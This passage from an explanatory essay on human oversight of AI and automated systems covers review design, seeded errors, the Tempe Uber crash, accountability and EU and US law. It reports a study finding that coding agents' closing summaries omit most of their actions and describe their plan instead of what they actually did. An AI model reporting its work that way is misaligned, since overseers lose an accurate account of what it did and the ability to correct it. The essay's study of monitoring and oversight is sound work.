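A safeguard may also share a fault with the system it protects. Cruise's collision detector relied on the same faulty tracking as the rest of the car. The car finally stopped because it detected a difference in wheel speeds, which didn't depend on tracking. Without that, it might have dragged the woman up to 100 feet. Simplex has a similar weakness because, as *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* points out, it keeps a system safe only if the safety controller and the decision module run correctly. *S3A* moves both to a separate chip so that a fault or malware in the main processor can't reach them. The F-16's system could fly the jet into the ground if its navigation unit failed and the system mistook down for up, so it does not act when it detects a fault in a component it depends on.

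An agent and its safeguards often fail together for more ordinary reasons. A monitor that reads only the agent's summary will miss whatever the agent left out, and a backup is little use if the agent has permission to delete it. Keeping the backup under a separate account takes very little effort.

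## How should the work of reviewing be designed?

A person who reads only an agent's summary also misses whatever the agent left out, which is usually most of the work. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared coding agents' closing messages with their action logs in 5,851 sessions with real developers. The messages mentioned about one action in eleven. A language model given only the message could reconstruct roughly a fifth of the log.

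Agents' summary messages were about as incomplete in sessions that later needed human correction as in other sessions, so a reader can't tell from a message's completeness which sessions will need correction. The further an agent departed from its plan, the more its message tended to describe the plan instead of the work. It is unclear how often the messages contain false claims, because the automated method for judging them agreed with a human reader on only 55 of 99 claims.

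### Evidence a reviewer can check

Checking the final answer isn't enough either. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), a primer from the research institute Data & Society, describes an agent that had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and off. It should have averaged each fly's speed and then averaged across the group, but it used one fly to represent them all. By chance, that fly's speed was close to the group average, so the answer passed.

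Showing the reviewer everything can give them too much to read. Passi and Singh cite a system in which five agents exchanged 90 messages, totaling 7,230 words, to work out which two presidential birthplaces are farthest apart. Reading the messages would take about half an hour.

A more useful display shows evidence that would look wrong if the work were wrong. In the same laboratory, a researcher checked another analysis by plotting the positions of a walking fly's left and right front legs. The legs should move in opposite phase, and a reviewer can see at a glance whether they do. But the plot can't reveal every error. If the agent had shifted every label by one video frame, the curves would look the same.

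*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tested several displays for a web-browsing agent. In the first study, 12 people used a standard display that listed every step. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes, and 10 of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six, the agent had guessed the child's price. Three of those six users noticed, but none of them found the right answer.

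For the final study, the researchers built a display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, each linked to the relevant part of the record. Another 12 people used both this display and the standard one. With the new display, they identified wrong answers faster, in an average of 230 seconds instead of 271. But they judged 37 of 48 answers correctly, only two more than with the standard one. They were also more confident in the wrong answers they accepted (4.8 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.6 for the standard display).

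The green ticks beside completed requirements may have caused some of that false confidence. The new display made the agent's account easier to navigate but did not check it, so a requirement that the agent wrongly reported as met still got a tick. Participants could also look up the answers themselves, which may have narrowed the difference between the displays.

*AgentGUI* (2026) reports a similar gain in speed. Eight people answered questions about agents' runs in an average of 90 seconds each, compared with 145 seconds on an ordinary dashboard. Most of the questions were about what had happened, so the result doesn't show that people would catch more errors.

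Explanations help if they make checking easier. *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (2026) cites research in which people relied less on wrong answers when explanations made the answers easier to check. *HANSEL* (2026) cites work in which extra explanations took up time without improving decisions. For example, "This total comes from line 12 of the invoice" gives a reviewer something to look up, but "I carefully verified the total" doesn't.

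Confidence scores can also direct reviewers' attention, but only if they predict errors. In the earlier test on patient records, some models' scores predicted errors much better than others'. A company should compare the scores with known errors on its own cases before it displays them to reviewers.

### Who should answer first?

Answering before seeing the machine's answer didn't make people more accurate in the heart sound experiment, and a trial with 70 doctors found no clear benefit either. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues gave the doctors written cases and a customised version of GPT-4. Those who saw the AI's diagnosis first scored 85%, and those who answered first and could then revise scored 82%. The true difference could plausibly be anywhere from about 8 points in favour of seeing the AI first to 2 points in favour of answering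 first.

The doctors also influenced the AI. Doctors who answered first pasted their answers into the chat along with the case. The AI had instructions to ignore those answers, but in a sample of these cases, its list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% when the AI went first.

A hospital could avoid this by sending the AI only the case, then revealing the clinician's and the AI's answers together. The trial didn't test that arrangement, so it may not improve the final diagnosis, but it would at least preserve a record of both independent answers.

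### Friction, workload and practice

Mitchell and colleagues recommend adding friction at important moments. For example, a reviewer might have to answer "What evidence would change your mind?" before approving. They also cite early evidence that people may dislike systems that reduce overreliance.

Slowing reviewers down isn't enough. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, review attempts to stop people missing rare targets in pictures. Making people wait before answering didn't solve the problem, and neither did showing them which areas they hadn't looked at. In *Looks Fine to Me*, people supervising a coding agent sometimes ran generic checks that couldn't have exposed the defect. Slowing reviewers down would probably work better if they had to use the time to run a test the program could fail, such as giving it an empty file.

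Too much work can lead reviewers to skim instead of checking carefully. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave groups of psychologists and computer scientists 20 minutes to oversee an AI that had graded 82 student answers, which left less than 15 seconds per answer. Many participants tried to regrade everything and found the work frustrating. The participants then designed their own interfaces, some of which had no "accept" button for each answer, separated finding errors from fixing them, or reminded people to take breaks. Faas and colleagues didn't test whether these changes help people catch more errors.

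A reviewer's daily limit should be based on how long a proper check takes. If a check takes three minutes and a reviewer can do four hours of careful checking a day, the limit is 80 outputs. A company whose machine produces 400 a day should choose which 80 to review instead of asking the reviewer to skim them all.

Mitchell and colleagues also recommend enforced breaks, shared shifts and rotation between tasks. Research on fatigue reasonably supports these measures, but the inventory includes no trial showing which schedule works for people who oversee agents.

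Rotation can include regular practice without AI. A radiologist who reads 500 scans a week might read 25 of them unaided. Nobody knows whether that is enough to maintain their skill, and the simple model of skill loss discussed earlier is too sensitive to its assumptions to settle the question.

Colleagues may also help reviewers keep their skills. Banks (2026) argues in *Humans-around-the-loop* that confident AI answers may discourage professionals from asking each other for advice. A weekly discussion of difficult cases would be an easy way to counter this, though its effect on error detection is unknown.

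### Fake weapons in real luggage

Airports use threat image projection to make rare threats seem less rare. Software inserts a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb into the image of a passenger's bag, and a screener who flags it learns at once that it was a test. Many countries require this system, which also measures screeners' performance. At many European airports, screeners who catch too few of the fake threats must retrain and pass a test before returning to work.

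Becker and colleagues tested the idea on students searching for rare letters on a screen. In one experiment, the students found 75.6% of the real targets when the researchers added test targets, compared with 68.0% without them, and false alarms didn't increase. Eye tracking showed that the students looked earlier at items resembling the most common test target, but didn't look at more items.

In one experiment, students got no better at finding a type of target that never appeared in the tests, which suggests that seeded errors must resemble the real ones. Another experiment suggested that the tests worked by making targets seem more common, and that feedback alone didn't explain the benefit. If so, the benefit may fade when the seeding stops. Security staff searching luggage may respond differently from students searching for letters.

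Making realistic seeds is difficult. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), 51 screeners at a European airport rated 600 test images. They found 34% unrealistic in some way, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse, where no terrorist would hide it. The problem affected 65% of images with loose items in a tray, but only 8% of those with bags. Screeners who learn to recognise fakes can score well without getting better at finding weapons.

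Seeded errors also limit the cost of paying reviewers to be careful. In the earlier example, a check took $1 worth of effort and caught 80% of errors. If 2% of outputs contain seeded errors, a bonus of $62.50 for catching each one makes checking worthwhile, because 0.8 × 0.02 × $62.50 = $1. The employer then pays about $1 per output however rarely the AI fails, whereas without seeded errors the cost rises as the AI improves. The employer would also have to penalise mistaken objections, or a reviewer could collect every bonus by objecting to everything.

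### What does a score on 50 seeded errors show?

Suppose a reviewer catches 40 of 50 seeded errors. The usual 95% margin of uncertainty is

1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2 / 50) = 0.11

The reviewer's long-run detection rate on similar errors is therefore probably between 69% and 91%. Halving the margin would take 200 seeds.

That makes 50 seeds a rough basis for judging individuals. If the pass mark is 40, a reviewer who catches 85% in the long run will fail about 12% of the time, and one who catches 75% will pass about 26% of the time. Even a reviewer with a perfect score could be missing nearly 6% of such errors.

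The margin of error accounts only for chance, so the score can still be misleading if some of the planted errors are unrealistic. Suppose a reviewer catches 40 of 50 planted errors, or 80%. If 17 of the 50 were obvious fakes and the reviewer caught all of them, the reviewer caught only 23 of the 33 realistic ones, or about 70%.

The score also leaves out false alarms. According to *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage*, screeners decide whether a bag needs a second search. Someone who flagged every bag would catch all 50 fake threats but bring the checkpoint to a halt. The airport therefore also has to count the harmless bags each screener flags.

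With those cautions, the score can help estimate how many real errors the reviewer missed. If the same reviewer found 8 real errors in that period, an 80% detection rate implies there were about 10, so the reviewer missed about 2. This works only if the real errors are about as easy to find as the seeded ones.

### Reviewing AI agents

Most agent actions don't need a person's approval. The agents in Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's data took an average of 61 actions per session, and only 0.3% of these matched a list of commands that are hard to undo, such as deleting a folder and its contents. Requiring approval for those commands alone would produce about one request every five sessions. The list doesn't cover payments or emails, so a company would need to add its own rules for those. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends an explicit rule for each type of consequential action, including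 money transfers, password handling and changes to permissions.

Approval requests should also state the consequences of the action, because making fewer requests won't guarantee careful answers. In Anthropic's experiment, most testers approved a dangerous command even early in a session. "Delete 4,310 files, 212 of which have no backup" is much easier to judge than a line of code. Software should calculate those numbers from the files, because the agent's description may be wrong.

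Plans need the same treatment. *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* cites evidence that plausible but flawed plans easily mislead people and recommends ways to verify each step as the agent carries it out. Mitchell and colleagues suggest grouping related actions, so that a reviewer sees ten edits to a program as one set of changes.

These and other proposals have very different amounts of evidence behind them:

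| Proposal | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Have the reviewer answer first | Two experiments found no clear overall gain in accuracy |
| List requirements and assumptions, with links to the record | 12 people found errors faster, with little change in accuracy |
| Seed known errors | Students found more rare targets, but not of types missing from the seeds |
| Run automatic checks before asking a person | Anthropic's check blocked far more planted dangerous commands than human testers did |
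| Group actions, rotate reviewers and schedule unaided practice | Earlier research supports the ideas, but Mitchell and colleagues report no trials with agents |
| Let users click on part of an output to see the steps behind it | Passi and Singh base this on fieldwork and report no trial |
| Track whether reviewers ask for more evidence when stakes rise | New idea from Mitchell and colleagues, with no trial yet |
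| Track whether an agent's style changes as reviewers tire | New idea from Mitchell and colleagues, with no trial yet |

Reviewing a sample of completed work avoids interrupting anyone, but it is better at finding common errors than rare ones. If one task in 100 contains an error, a random sample of 50 tasks has a 39% chance of containing any errors. A sample of about 300 raises that chance to 95%. A company could also review a targeted sample of runs that were unusually long or had many failed commands. The reviewer should see the log as well as the answer, or they will miss another case like the single fruit fly.

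### Patterns across many reviews

Some problems are too small for any one reviewer to notice. Suppose ten radiologists each review 100 scans a week and normally override the detector on 5% of them. After a software update, the rate rises to 8%. Each radiologist now makes about eight overrides a week instead of five, but even at the old rate, each would make eight or more in about one week in eight. Across the department, the weekly total rises from about 50 to 80. At the old rate, a total of 80 or more would occur by chance less than once in 10,000 weeks.

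If radiologists start overriding the detector more often, the hospital still has to find out why. The detector may have become worse, or the radiologists may have heard about a mistake and become more suspicious. A fall in overrides could likewise mean that the detector's outputs have improved or that the radiologists are tired.

Seeded errors can help separate these explanations. If radiologists override the detector less often but still catch the same share of seeded errors, the detector has probably improved. If they also catch a smaller share of them, their attention may be slipping. The hospital could then break down the results by scanner, patient group and time of day to see where the change occurred.

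Mitchell and colleagues also suggest tracking review times. It is a warning sign if reviewers spend less time on each case but approve just as many, or spend no longer on complicated cases than on simple ones. They acknowledge that this is workplace surveillance and that people may game any measure used to judge them. For instance, a reviewer who knows that short reviews look bad can leave a scan open while doing something else. Reporting these figures for teams instead of individuals would reduce the pressure to do this, but would make it harder to identify reviewers who need help.

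### Does the review improve decisions?

People in several of these studies were confident while missing errors, so how careful reviewers feel is weak evidence that oversight works. The best test compares the performance of the person and machine working together against that of each working alone.

Everett and colleagues' trial shows why doctors using AI should be compared with the AI alone as well as with doctors working without it. Doctors scored 75% without AI and 82–85% with it, so the AI clearly helped them. The AI alone scored 87%. That score came from only 30 responses and wasn't significantly better than the doctors' scores with AI, but the trial gives no evidence that the doctors improved on the AI's answers.

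The hospital can easily collect the machine-alone result during normal work by saving each of the machine's answers before anyone changes it. It can get the person-alone result from the scans that radiologists read for practice, if it chooses those scans at random. The correct diagnosis has to come from another source, such as follow-up scans, because the reviewers can't mark their own work.

The hospital also has to decide in advance how to weigh the errors. Here is an invented result for three comparable sets of 1,000 scans, each with 50 bleeds, counting a miss as ten times as bad as a false alarm:

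| | Misses | False alarms | Total errors | Weighted harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine alone | 5 | 95 | 100 | 145 |
| Radiologist alone | 4 | 60 | 64 | 100 |
| Together | 2 | 70 | 72 | 90 |

The radiologist alone makes the fewest errors, but the combination does the least harm. The hospital would also need to compare the time each arrangement takes.

A thousand scans would be too few to show whether the miss rate had fallen, because two misses instead of four could easily be luck. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 10% to 5%, the hospital would need about 430 bleeds in each group, or about 8,600 scans. Comparing the machine's answer with the final answer on the same scans can reduce the number of scans needed. Hospitals that use the same detector and similar review procedures could also pool their results.

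## Who is accountable when oversight fails?

Even a carefully tested hospital review process will let some errors through. If one harms a patient, the radiologist who approved the result is the easiest person to blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this position a moral crumple zone. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that the human operator of an automated system can similarly absorb the blame for its failure, despite having had little control over it. According to *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025), blaming the operator protects the machine instead of the person and can keep a faulty system in use.

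We normally hold people responsible for a machine's behaviour only if they could have foreseen and controlled it. A machine that learns may do things that its makers couldn't predict and its operator couldn't prevent. The philosopher Andreas Matthias worried that nobody can fairly take the blame in such cases, and he called this a responsibility gap.

### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs what the software did:

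| Seconds before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar detects Herzberg, and the software labels her a vehicle |
| 5.2 | The label changes to "other", and the software predicts that she will stay still |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | The label switches between "vehicle" and "other" |
| 2.6 | The label changes to "bicycle" |
| 1.5 | The label returns to "other", and the software plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | The label is "bicycle" again, she is fully in the car's path, and the software recognises an emergency |
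| 0.2 | The car sounds an alert and plans to slow down gradually |
| 0.02 | The safety driver takes the wheel |

The software discarded its record of Herzberg's movements whenever it changed her label, so it kept treating her as a new object. Its designers had also not accounted for people crossing away from a crosswalk. When the software finally recognised the emergency, it did not brake for another second, because Uber wanted to avoid braking violently for false alarms. After that, it would brake hard only if this could prevent the collision completely. Otherwise it relied on the driver.

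Uber had also arranged for Volvo's own collision warning and automatic braking to switch off whenever Uber's software was driving. Both companies considered the two systems incompatible, partly because their radars used the same frequencies. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's movements, assuming ideal sensors. In the simulations, its automatic braking avoided hitting her in 17 cases and reduced the impact speed to under 10 mph in the other three. After the crash, Uber changed its radar frequency and got the two systems to work together.

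The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was alone in the car. Uber had used two operators per car until the autumn of 2017, when it gave both jobs to one person. Vasquez spent 34% of the time the car was moving looking down towards the bottom of the centre console. She looked down 6 seconds before the impact and didn't look up until about 1 second before it. The NTSB concluded that her personal phone, which was streaming a television show, had distracted her. According to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023), her lawyers said she was instead looking at work messages on a company phone while the show played on her own phone on the passenger seat.

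An attentive driver could probably have stopped. At 44 mph, a driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react travels about 30 metres before braking, and on that road the car could have stopped in another 22 metres. To stop in time, Vasquez therefore had to notice Herzberg no later than about 2.6 seconds before impact. Investigators found that the street lighting was good enough and that nothing blocked Vasquez's view even 5.6 seconds before impact. The car's alert came 0.2 seconds before impact, too late for her to stop.

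### Who answered for the crash?

The NTSB named the driver's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of its drivers and lack of measures against complacency as contributing causes, along with Herzberg's decision to cross there and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. The NTSB investigates accidents to prevent more of them and doesn't assign legal blame.

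Only Vasquez faced criminal charges. Polk (2019), a county attorney, reviewed the case because the local prosecutor's office had previously worked with Uber. She found "no basis for criminal liability" for the company but gave no reasons in her letter. A grand jury then indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide (KJZZ, *Negligent Homicide Charges Filed In Tempe Self-Driving Uber Death*, 2020). In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and the judge gave her three years of supervised probation.

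Chiodo and colleagues write that both criminal and civil liability fell on Vasquez. Fortune (2019) reported that Uber settled with Herzberg's family, which casts doubt on the claim about civil liability, although a settlement isn't a finding of liability.

In *Defendant's Motion to Remand for a New Determination of Probable Cause*, Vasquez's lawyers, Kratter and Morrison, argued that the prosecution had let the grand jury compare her with the driver of an ordinary car, when it should have compared her with someone whose job is to monitor an automated one. The difference matters because the charge required a gross deviation from the care a reasonable person would take in the same situation. The NTSB called long distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency", and it is hard to call typical behaviour a gross deviation. But Uber banned its operators from using phones, and looking away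 from the road for five seconds at 44 mph is dangerous in any car. Vasquez pleaded guilty, so no jury decided the question.

The crash fits Elish's idea only partly. Vasquez received all the criminal punishment for a death that Uber's decisions had made more likely, but she had real control, because she could have braked. The crash fits Matthias's idea less well. Uber's engineers chose to discard the tracking history, ignore jaywalkers and delay the braking, and its managers chose to remove the second operator. None of these choices required anyone to predict what a learning machine would do. A responsibility gap is more likely when, for example, an AI agent passes every reasonable test and then deletes a database for reasons nobody can trace.

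### When is it fair to blame an overseer?

It is fair to blame an overseer for missing an error only if they had enough information to recognise it, enough time to act, the competence to choose the right action and the authority to carry it out.

The 2019 fire at Notre-Dame in Paris, which Chiodo and colleagues describe, shows how badly an employer can fail to give the person overseeing a system what the job requires. The cathedral's alarm was not an AI system, but it depended on a person in a similar way. It sent the word "fire", without an exact location, to an employee working unsupervised on his third day in the job. He had to have a guard check the attic, a six-minute climb, and the guard went to the wrong building. The employee then phoned his manager, who didn't answer. Nobody called the fire brigade until more than half an hour after the first alert. The employee could have called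 them sooner, but it would be absurd to hold him mainly responsible.

Some overseers are experts without authority. In 2020, an algorithm set about 40% of British students' exam grades below their teachers' predictions. The regulator had an outside advisory group, but according to the EDPS, the EU's privacy watchdog, the group had no power to change how the regulator used the algorithm.

Formal authority to override a system may not be enough either. The EDPS notes that operators may be afraid to override a system in case it later proves right. The lawyer Nanda Min Htin, in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, describes a similar problem for social workers who use risk scores. People blame them for ignoring the data if they override a score and a child comes to harm, but also blame them if they follow a score that discriminates.

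Vasquez seems to pass the test if we consider only a few seconds of driving. She could see the road, had several seconds to act, had finished a three-week training course and 73 laps of the route, and could brake whenever she liked. But her job was to stay alert for hours while the car drove itself, and Uber told operators to hold their hands above the wheel and a foot above the brake the whole time. People can't reliably keep up that kind of attention, as earlier sections showed, so it seems fair to hold her responsible for having a show playing but not for every lapse of attention. Uber's responsibility doesn't reduce hers, since both can be responsible for the same death.

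### What can an approver answer for?

Chiodo and colleagues classify human roles with an idea from the theory of computation. They treat the person as an "oracle", an outside source of answers that a program can consult, and ask whether those answers can change the program's output. Stopping the program doesn't count as changing its output. Their example is a program that plans a car journey:

| Arrangement | What the person can do | Example |
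|---|---|---|
| Trivial monitoring | Only stop the process | Accept or ignore a single route |
| Endpoint action | Make one real choice at the end | Choose the fastest route or the one that uses least fuel |
| Involved interaction | Give answers that change later steps, with no fixed limit on how many | Explain the purpose of the trip, and perhaps end up taking a train |

Someone who can only approve or reject an output is a trivial monitor. "Trivial" describes the person's effect on the calculation, and rejecting a bad output can still save a life. But this limited role restricts what the person can fairly be held accountable for. A loan officer who sees a credit score and two buttons can be responsible for approving an obviously wrong loan, but not for a score that used somebody else's debts or for a better loan the program never offered.

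Chiodo and colleagues also sort failures by whether they begin in the AI, the workflow, the interface, the person or outside pressures such as bad laws. An approver controls at most some of the failures that begin in the person, because the employer usually decides how many cases a tired approver has to read.

The classification is less useful for judging how much harm a person can prevent. Chiodo and colleagues class Vasquez as a trivial monitor, yet she could have taken the wheel and steered around Herzberg. They would like the law to encourage involved interaction, but more questions may produce more approval fatigue, and at 44 mph there is no time for the car and its operator to exchange questions and answers. They acknowledge that two roles can be mathematically equivalent but very different in practice. For example, answering 20 yes-or-no questions is equivalent to choosing from a list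 of 1,048,576 options, but nobody could read a list that long.

They also argue that greater human involvement unavoidably makes responsibility harder to trace, since each of the person's answers affects the machine's next step and each step affects the person's next answer. This is a real difficulty, but "unavoidably" seems too strong. If engineers have a complete log, they can often rerun the process with one human answer changed and see whether the outcome changes.

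### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act has detailed rules on oversight, but the main ones don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July, and White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains that it postponed most of the duties for high-risk systems. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, gives the new dates:

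- 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment and some biometric systems
- 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate

The delay happened partly because the technical standards weren't ready. By October, the standards bodies had published one, on quality management, and were still working on the rest.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires companies that develop high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret and override the system's output, and stop it. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must also monitor how each system performs, keep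 its logs for at least six months and report serious incidents. Together, the articles cover information, competence and authority fairly well, but neither sets a minimum time for each case. An employer could therefore give a well-trained overseer only 15 seconds per decision.

Article 14 has a stricter rule for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. Separate checks matter because a second checker who sees the first one's answer may just copy it, but a lookalike can still fool both. The rule does not apply to policing, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate.

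Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, already generally prohibits decisions "based solely on automated processing" if they have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. It makes exceptions for some contracts, decisions authorised by law and explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

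A company might try to avoid Article 22 by having an employee sign off on each decision. The EU's Court of Justice made this harder in December 2023 in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. It held that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score when deciding whether to offer a contract. The rule then applies to the agency even if the lender makes the final decision. Chiodo and colleagues conclude that an apparent human choice can amount to trivial monitoring if the person considers only the score. The EDPS similarly recommends that organisations treat a system as automated by default when its operators rely heavily on its recommendations.

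### Negligence in the United States

In the United States, an injured person will often have to prove negligence, the failure to take reasonable care. Htin analyses oversight with the Learned Hand formula, named after an American judge. A party is negligent if it omitted a precaution whose burden B was less than the probability of harm P times the size of the loss L:

B < P × L

Suppose a second operator in a test car costs $300 per shift and would prevent one death every 20,000 shifts. If a court values the loss from each death at $10 million, the operator prevents an average loss of $500 per shift, and a company that leaves the seat empty is negligent. If the operator would prevent only one death every 50,000 shifts, the company isn't negligent, because the average loss prevented is $200 per shift, less than the operator costs.

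Htin argues that the formula fails when the precaution is human vigilance. If a hospital buys an AI because it detects patterns that doctors can't, asking a doctor to verify its output imposes a burden that "approaches infinity". A court might then find that nobody was negligent, or decide in hindsight that somebody must have been. But a doctor's check is only one possible precaution. The hospital could have tested the AI against biopsy results before using it, at a cost that a court can estimate.

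Htin proposes moving the main duties away from the overseer. An organisation that assigned a person to oversee an AI system would be negligent unless it also designed the job around human abilities and trained the person for the system's failures. If a system caused harm that nobody could explain, courts would presume the developer was negligent unless it could show it had followed a recognised standard for managing risk. Both the organisation and the developer would have to monitor the system after release and report failures. The EU's Product Liability Directive already has a related presumption for cases where technical complexity makes it excessively difficult for a victim to prove the cause.

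The presumption is useful because developers hold most of the evidence. The defence is weaker, because a developer can follow a risk-management standard perfectly and still sell a system whose errors no one can catch. Texas already gives legal protection to developers who comply with the federal government's AI risk framework or another nationally recognised one. A better defence would also require test results showing how many errors the overseers caught.

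### Does required oversight protect flawed systems?

Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, argued in 2022 that laws requiring human oversight can make things worse, because people generally can't provide the oversight these laws require, yet having them there makes a flawed algorithm look safe enough to use. Their presence also protects the agencies that use the algorithm and the companies that sell it from blame. Suppose a welfare office buys a poor fraud detector and has caseworkers approve its results. When innocent people are accused, the vendor can say that the caseworkers made the decision, and the office can say that it followed the oversight law.

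Green wants agencies to justify using an algorithm at all. Under his proposal, an agency would have to show evidence that its planned oversight works, and get public approval, before adopting the system. Removing the caseworkers wouldn't improve the fraud detector, but that objection doesn't address whether the agency was justified in using it.

People who defend a mandatory human decision have better arguments. One is that involving a person serves purposes besides catching errors. The legal scholars Crootof, Kaminski and Price list several, including slowing a process down and respecting the dignity of the person it affects. Someone who loses their benefits may want to explain their circumstances to a human who can understand them, even if that human is no more accurate than the machine. Another, which Chiodo and colleagues attribute to Salloch and Eriksen, is that a doctor who has to discuss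 an AI's advice with the patient must first justify relying on it. That could reduce automation bias.

These are good reasons to keep a person involved in some decisions, but only if the person has real power. A caseworker who listens sympathetically but can't change the result does very little for the claimant and gives the welfare office the cover that Green objects to. Someone defending the human decision could therefore accept most of Green's proposal. Both sides need to know how often caseworkers change decisions and whether they change the right ones.

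### Comparing the remedies

The Tempe crash is a useful test of the main proposals because investigators documented it so thoroughly:

| Remedy | What it could have changed in Tempe | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Legal duties on developers and deployers | Uber would have had more reason to keep the Volvo brakes and the second operator | Courts usually act only after the harm |
| Proof before deployment that oversight works | Uber would have had to test whether a lone operator stays alert | People concentrate better when they know it is a test |
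| Logs | Nothing on their own, because Uber already filmed its operators | Somebody has to look at them |
| Incident reports | Regulators could have learned that operators were using phones | Companies may stop looking for problems they would have to report |
| Outside audit | An auditor could have watched the videos | The auditor needs access and independence |

Uber had most of the evidence it needed. Between April 2017 and February 2018, it caught 18 operators breaking its phone rule, retrained nine and fired the other nine. Managers usually checked the videos only after someone reported a possible violation, and investigators found no sign that anybody had reviewed Vasquez's. Spot checks would have taken little time. If an operator looks down 34% of the time, as Vasquez did on the night of the crash, ten random moments from the video have a 98% chance of including at least one downward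 glance. One glance would prove nothing, but downward glances in three or four of the ten moments would be a good reason to watch the rest of the video.

An outside auditor could do the same for a hospital or a welfare office by sampling approvals and checking how long each took and whether the reviewer opened the evidence. Uber would have passed an audit that checked only whether a reviewer existed, because it had a trained operator in the driver's seat.

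Incident reports are most useful when many organisations share them. Htin compares shared reports to the American database of harmful drug reactions, and points out that the reports would help courts estimate P in the negligence formula. After enough reports of the same failure, a company could no longer call it unforeseeable. Insurers could use the reports to charge more for systems with weak oversight. But people can report only the errors they notice, so a low number of reports may mean either that a system is safe or that its overseers are missing its mistakes. Seeded errors would help a regulator tell these cases apart.

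Requiring companies to prove before deployment that their oversight works is the only one of these remedies that tests the overseer before anyone gets hurt. The NTSB recommended a modest version, in which Arizona would require companies to submit a plan for managing inattentive operators before testing their cars on public roads. But a written plan doesn't ensure that operators pay attention, and Uber already had a rule against using phones. A stronger requirement would be a trial in which operators supervise a car for whole shifts on a closed track, where a dummy pedestrian rarely steps out. If too many operators failed to stop the car in time, the company would have to change the job or the car before using public roads.
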